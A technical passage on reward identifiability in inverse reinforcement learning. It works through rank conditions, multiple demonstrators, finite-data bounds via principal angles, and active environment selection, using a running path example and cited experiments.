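Suppose the true reward has the form $r(s)$. Any other state-only reward that fits the demonstrations differs from it by a shaping term $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$ that is the same for every action. All actions in a state must therefore lead to the same expected potential. On the path, the two actions in A lead to B and to A, so $\Phi(\text{B}) = \Phi(\text{A})$. The two actions in B lead to G and to A, so $\Phi(\text{G}) = \Phi(\text{A})$. Only constant potentials survive, and they add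 the same number to every step. (This is harmless only if the agent keeps receiving that number in G.)

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the general test, taken from Cao and colleagues. It uses the matrix formed by subtracting every other action's transition matrix from the first action's and stacking the differences. Demonstrations identify a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank $|\mathcal{S}|-1$. The path meets this condition, since its matrix has the required rank of 2.

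The test assumes that a state-only reward exists, but the path reward also depends on the action, since in B it rewards walking but not going back. The demonstrations don't reveal this, because a reward of 1/9 for each step spent in G and 0 elsewhere gives exactly the original advantages of −0.09 and −0.19, and so fits a noisy demonstrator perfectly. If walking and waiting in A swap outcomes, an agent trained on this state-only reward still reaches the goal and loses nothing. But if the two actions in B swap outcomes, walking leads back to A and the true reward for it is still 1. The best policy then shuttles between A and B for a return of 4.74 starting from A, while the agent with the state-only reward goes to G and gets 0.

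A state-only reward can always fit here because there are only two advantages to match, and two differences in potential are enough to match them. With more actions per state, there are more advantages than potentials, so a false assumption usually produces a poor fit.

The best-known method built on this assumption is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2017. It trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the agent's, and trains the agent to produce steps that the classifier mistakes for the demonstrator's. Inside the classifier, one network represents the reward and a second represents a potential, so that shaping ends up in the second network and can be discarded. Their argument that this recovers the reward assumes that transitions are deterministic and that the true reward depends only on the state. They tested transfer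 in a maze with a moved wall and on a simulated four-legged robot with two disabled legs. The learned reward transferred much better when it could depend only on the state than when it could also depend on the action.

Cao and colleagues later replaced the theoretical conditions with more general ones that are both necessary and sufficient. But in the maze experiments by Gleave and colleagues described earlier, policies trained from scratch on the state-only reward did badly, whether or not the wall was moved. The identification result assumes unlimited data in every state, whereas the adversarial method gets data mostly from the states its own policy visits.

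### Observing the same demonstrator in several environments

Now let the reward depend on the action again, and suppose the same noisy demonstrator acts under two transition laws, $P_1$ and $P_2$, possibly with different discounts. A candidate reward fits the first set of demonstrations if it differs from the true one by a shaping term under $P_1$, and the second set if it differs by a shaping term under $P_2$. To fit both, the difference must be a shaping term under both laws, so there must be potentials $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ with

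$$\gamma_1\,\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[\Phi_1(s')] - \Phi_1(s) = \gamma_2\,\mathbb{E}_{P_2}[\Phi_2(s')] - \Phi_2(s)$$

for every state and action. Constant potentials always satisfy this. If nothing else does, the two sets of demonstrations identify the reward up to a constant, as Cao and colleagues prove. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition in the language of shaping: identification fails if one can shape the reward in each environment, other than trivially, and arrive at the same result.

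Rolland and colleagues turn this into something a program can check. Let $M_i$ be the matrix that converts a potential into its shaping term under $P_i$, with one row for each state and action. Placing the two matrices side by side gives $2|\mathcal{S}|$ columns, and the number of independent solutions to the equation above is $2|\mathcal{S}|$ minus the rank. The constants account for one solution, so the demonstrations identify the reward up to a constant if and only if

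$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\,M_1 \;\; M_2\,] = 2|\mathcal{S}| - 1.$$

To apply this to the path, we treat G as an ordinary state with two actions that both stay there. There are three states, so the rank needs to be 5. Suppose the second environment is the same path with the outcomes of walking and waiting in A swapped. The steps in G and B, which are the same in both environments, force $\Phi_1 = \Phi_2$. The steps in A then force $\Phi(\text{A}) = \Phi(\text{B})$, but $\Phi(\text{G})$ can still differ from them. That leaves two independent solutions, so the rank is only 4.

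With $\Phi(\text{A}) = \Phi(\text{B}) = c$ and $\Phi(\text{G}) = 0$, the surviving shaping term subtracts $0.1c$ from both actions in A and from going back, and $c$ from the final walk to G. We can't tell from the demonstrations whether the person values reaching the goal or dislikes being on the path.

If going back from B also leads to G in the second environment, the potentials of A and G must be equal as well, and the rank is 5. Both changes are needed. Redirecting only the "back" action leaves $\Phi(\text{B})$ free, and the rank is again 4. The two changes could also be split between the second environment and a third, since the rank test extends to any number of demonstrators.

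Rolland and colleagues randomly generated 100 pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and found the full rank of 35 for every pair. But practical changes to an environment are rarely random. They tend to alter only a few actions, as the exchange in A does.

Observing a demonstrator at two different discounts in the same environment can also work. Rolland and colleagues prove that if both discounts are known, these observations identify an action-dependent reward up to a constant, under the same condition that identifies a state-only reward from one demonstrator. The path meets this condition, so discounts of 0.9 and 0.7 would be enough. However, an experimenter can set the discount of a simulated demonstrator but not of a person, and a slightly wrong discount can badly distort the inferred reward.

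In 2016, before these results, Amin and Singh proposed choosing the environments. According to Cao and colleagues' summary, suitable environments identify a state-only reward up to a constant and a scale. Amin and Singh assume an optimal demonstrator, so each choice shows only which option is better, and the learner needs more environments than it would with a noisy demonstrator. For example, an environment can offer a choice between a middling state and a gamble, like the lotteries described earlier. If the learner adjusts the odds after each choice, it can halve the range of possible values for the middling state each time, so ten such environments locate that value to within a thousandth of the original range.

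### When full identification is impossible or unnecessary

Some environments never reach the required rank because part of the state, such as the wind direction, changes independently of the agent and the rest of the state. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators can then identify the reward up to a constant. For any function $f$ of the wind direction, each environment has a potential, also a function of the wind direction alone, whose shaping term is $f$. Adding $f$ to the reward therefore never changes any demonstrator's behaviour.

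This ambiguity does no harm as long as the wind stays outside the agent's control, because $f$ then adds the same amount to every policy's return. So Rolland and colleagues also ask a weaker question: will every reward that fits the demonstrations produce the optimal policy in one given new environment? It will if and only if demonstrations from the new environment would narrow the reward down no further. Writing $M_3$ for the new environment's matrix, the condition is

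$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{bmatrix} M_1 & M_2 & 0 \\ M_1 & 0 & M_3 \end{bmatrix} = \operatorname{rank}\,[\,M_1\;\;M_2\,] + |\mathcal{S}|.$$

Demonstrations from the original path and from the version with A exchanged together pass this test for a slippery path, where walking from A fails half the time. The remaining shaping term has equal potentials in A and B, so it doesn't matter which of the two the agent lands in. A learner with demonstrations from the original path alone could lose all the available reward on the slippery path.

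The same two sources fail the test for a path where going back from B leads to G. With $c = 2$, the learned reward is −1 for walking from B and −0.2 for going back. Both actions now end in G, so the agent goes back and gets no reward, although walking would have earned 1.

In a grid world with 100 positions and four wind directions, Rolland and colleagues found that the rank improved with each added demonstrator up to the fourth and then stopped improving. Four demonstrators still did not identify the reward, but the recovered reward produced the optimal policy under wind distributions that no demonstrator had faced. They conjecture that the improvement stopped at four demonstrators because there were four wind directions.

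They also tested a model from finance in which a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The rank was 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward, but demonstrations from two firms facing small productivity shocks were still enough to predict the behaviour of a firm facing much larger ones. They could identify the reward exactly by assuming that it is a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, remaining capital and investment). This assumption is milder than requiring the reward to depend only on the state, because it lets the reward depend on investment, which is the firm's action.

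### Why the rank is not enough with finite data

A rank can be full even when the effect that makes it full is very small. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how this can cause problems in an example with two states and two actions, each labelled 0 and 1. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, the discount is 0.9 and the demonstrators are entropy-regularised with temperature 1.

In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. The demonstrator therefore has no reason to prefer either action and picks each half the time. In the second environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount $\beta$. The rank condition holds for every positive $\beta$.

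Suppose the learner returns the true reward with its sign reversed. In the first environment, this reversed reward fits the demonstrator's behavior perfectly, because the actions make no difference. In the second, with $\beta = 0.01$, the demonstrator takes action 0 in state 0 about 49.8% of the time, while the reversed reward predicts 50.2%. Separating these rates by two standard errors takes about 50,000 visits to state 0.

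In a third environment, action 0 keeps the agent in state 0, and action 1 takes it to state 1 for good. An agent trained on the reversed reward stays in state 0 as long as it can. Starting from either state with equal probability, it loses about 4.81 out of a possible 16.2, counting the entropy bonus. (The formula printed for this third law appears to contain a misprint. Taken literally it describes an environment in which the loss is only about 1.14.)

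The remedy is to measure how different the environments are. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour again use principal angles, the angles between the two subspaces of shaping terms. The smallest is always 0, because both subspaces contain the constants. The second smallest, $\theta_2$, is positive exactly when the rank condition holds. If each demonstrator's regret under the learned reward is at most $\hat\varepsilon$, then an agent trained on that reward in any environment satisfies

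$$\text{regret} \leq \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are the constants from the bound for a single demonstrator.

The proof is mostly geometric. A good fit in one environment places the learned reward within $\sqrt{2\hat\varepsilon/\sigma}$ of the true one, up to shaping in that environment, so the learned reward lies in a band around the true reward. A good fit in the other environment gives a second band, and the learned reward must lie where the two overlap. This overlap is small when the bands cross at a wide angle, but long and thin when they are nearly parallel. In the two-state example, the long overlap reaches the reversed reward.

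The table applies this to the path. In each row, the first environment is the original path, and the second has the outcomes in A swapped.

| Where "back" from B leads in the second environment | Rank (5 needed) | $\theta_2$ | $1/\sin^2(\theta_2/2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0° | unbounded |
| G once in 100 times, otherwise A | 5 | 0.26° | about 190,000 |
| G | 5 | 28° | 17 |

The last two rows have the same rank, but the bound is about 11,000 times weaker in the first of them. The number of demonstrations that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's learning algorithm needs grows as $1/\hat\varepsilon^2$, so the same guarantee would take over 100 million times as many there. The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are as pessimistic here as they were for one demonstrator, so the bound is again more useful for comparing environments than for predicting a loss.

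Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour confirmed the direction of the effect in an experiment on a 6×6 grid, where wind pushes the agent one step further with probability $\beta$. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind, with $\beta$ set to 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. The learner received between 1,000 and 1,000,000 trajectories of 100 steps from each demonstrator, and the experiment was repeated for ten random rewards. They then trained agents on the learned rewards in two new settings: a grid with a full-strength south wind, and a windless grid where the direction of each action was changed.

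Stronger winds gave a larger $\theta_2$, a learned reward closer to the true one, and lower regret in both new environments. The benefit was greater in the grid with rearranged actions. More demonstrations also brought the learned reward closer to the true one, but many were needed even on a 36-square grid. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute this need to overfitting and suggest using a more restricted class of rewards.

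### Letting the learner choose the environments

Collecting a demonstration usually takes more effort than changing the environment. A laboratory can change an object's friction in minutes, but every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Villin and colleagues therefore let the learner choose the environment for the next demonstration from a fixed list.

To choose the next environment, the learner calculates how strongly the demonstrator's policy would respond to a change in the reward, for each environment and each direction of change. Where the response is strong, each demonstration gives a lot of information about the reward in that direction, so a few are enough to estimate it accurately. The learner adds up the information from all demonstrations so far and picks the environment that offers the most information in directions where the total is still small.

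This calculation needs a rough estimate of the reward, because the response depends on the reward. The learner therefore visits every environment on the list in turn during a warm-up phase, then uses the criterion in an active phase. Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows the demonstrator's temperature. After the warm-up, the worst regret over the listed environments falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors. The length of the list affects how long the warm-up lasts, but not this rate. If the best policy in an unlisted environment depends on directions that no listed environment reveals, some error remains there however many demonstrations the learner sees.

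They tested the method on lists of 100 random mazes with three possible goals. A variant that chose mazes actively but skipped the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach a regret that took 100 when the mazes were visited in turn. The full two-phase method, which used a third of its demonstrations on the warm-up, matched this variant only after about 60. The proof needs the warm-up, but in these experiments it mostly wasted demonstrations.

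The most informative environment can be one in which the task is impossible. Active choice of environments often selected mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that no reachable square is better than another.

How much the choice helps depends on the list of environments. Villin and colleagues also generated lists of ten environments with 20 states each, trained on 100 demonstrations, and measured the worst regret over 1,000 new environments. The table shows this regret multiplied by 100.

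| How the learner picked environments | List with evenly spread differences | List with uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active, with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| In turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |

When the environments differed from one another about equally, visiting them in turn worked nearly as well as actively choosing among them, and most of the gain came from using more than one environment. Active choice helped when the differences were uneven. It then mostly selected environments whose rewards transferred well on average to the others, and the one most unlike the rest. When the environments were equivalent, active choice made no difference.

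### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

Often nobody can collect more demonstrations, and the learner has only one source environment and some data about how the target environment behaves. It then has to fix the potential by an assumption. Hao and colleagues use the normalisation described earlier, in which an anchor policy $\mu$ has a known average reward $g(s)$ in each state. Averaging the formula for the rewards that fit an entropy-regularised demonstrator over the anchor's actions gives

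$$g(s) = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[\log\pi(a \mid s)] + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[V(s')].$$

This is one equation for each unknown $V(s)$, and it has exactly one solution.

The usual procedure first estimates this reward and then uses it to solve the target task, so any error in fitting the source equations carries over to the target task. Hao and colleagues instead solve the source and target equations together. A small error in fitting the source equations then has no first-order effect on the target values, but errors in the estimated transition laws still have their full effect.

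They compared the two procedures in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations, using "no treatment" as the anchor. The target environment differed from the source in its dynamics, discount and temperature. The learner had 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes.

| Target temperature | Method | Squared error in state values | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | two steps | 83.4 | 0.171 |
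| 0.05 | joint | 6.7 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | two steps | 72.8 | 0.060 |
| 0.2 | joint | 6.3 | 0.057 |

In this simulator, the joint method cut the error in the values by more than 90% but the regret by only 2% to 4%, so it made little difference to the choice of treatments. A policy depends on differences between the values of actions, so its choices can stay nearly the same even when the values have large errors. The joint method is worth its extra complexity if somebody needs the values themselves, for instance to forecast outcomes.

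Neither procedure can correct a wrong anchor. Suppose each wait on the path really has a reward of $-0.1$, but the learner assumes that waiting and going back both give 0. To fit the demonstrations, it has to raise the value of A by $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$ and that of B by 0.9, which gives rewards of 0.19 for walking from A and 1.9 for walking from B. If the outcomes in A are then exchanged, walking on the spot is worth $0.19/0.1 = 1.9$ and going to the goal is worth $0.9 \times 1.9 = 1.71$. The agent therefore never leaves A and misses the 0.8 it could have earned. The joint method's guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it covers only the reward that the anchor defines. A good anchor is therefore an action whose reward somebody knows from outside the data, such as the price a firm gets for closing down.

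### An order of work

The rank and the angles depend only on the transition laws and the discounts, so it is best to compute them before anyone records a demonstration. For a few thousand states, this takes one singular value decomposition per pair of environments. When states are images or continuous measurements, the matrices can't be written down, so the tests can be run only on a simplified version of the task. The environments fail these tests if the rank is too low, or if $\theta_2$ is small enough that errors in the estimated transition laws could account for it. For the rank, Rolland and colleagues require the second smallest singular value to exceed $\epsilon\sqrt{2|\mathcal{A}|}$ times the larger discount, where no action's estimated transition matrix is off by more than $\epsilon$. In the path example, this threshold is $1.8\,\epsilon$. If the rank is too low but the deployment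 environment is known, the test for a third environment may still pass.

The next step is choosing environments, which takes most of the money because each one needs its own demonstrations. It also takes computing time, since every update of the reward requires solving the task again in each environment used so far. If adding another environment doesn't raise the rank, either the remaining ambiguity comes from something no agent controls, or the available changes all affect the same few actions. In either case, more demonstrations from the same list of environments won't help, but restricting the reward might.

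The learner can check some of its assumptions with little extra work by testing whether a single reward fits all the demonstrations. Two demonstrators with 20 states and 5 actions supply 160 independent action probabilities, while a reward has only 99 free values apart from the constant, so the probabilities must satisfy 61 conditions if one reward fits both demonstrators. If these conditions fail by more than sampling error allows, the demonstrators may have different rewards, or one of the assumed discounts, transition laws or models of their mistakes is wrong. The check can't detect a temperature that is wrong by the same factor for both demonstrators, because that error only rescales the reward. It also can't be used with a single demonstrator and an unrestricted reward, because some reward always fits.

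The test in a held-out environment requires another set of demonstrations and another training run. The reward has failed if the trained agent's behavior differs from the demonstrator's by more than sampling error and imperfect training can explain. Passing is weak evidence that the reward transfers if the held-out environment resembles the training ones. For example, every reward that fits demonstrations from the original path and the one with A exchanged passes a test on the slippery path, including the reward with $c = 2$, which fails when "back" leads to G. The held-out environment should therefore differ from the training ones in the same way as the deployment environment does.

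If ambiguity remains, it is safer to keep several rewards than to pick one. The singular value decomposition gives the directions in which the reward is free, so producing candidates takes little computation, and most of the added computation is one training run for each. In the path example, candidates with $c$ equal to −2, 0 and 2 would be enough to expose the problem. In the environment where "back" leads to G, the first two make walking optimal from B, and the third makes going back optimal. When candidates disagree, the engineer can choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, as Lazzati and Metelli recommend, or ask the demonstrator about that one choice. If the answer fits none of the candidates, the true reward was not in the set, and one of the assumptions behind the set is false.
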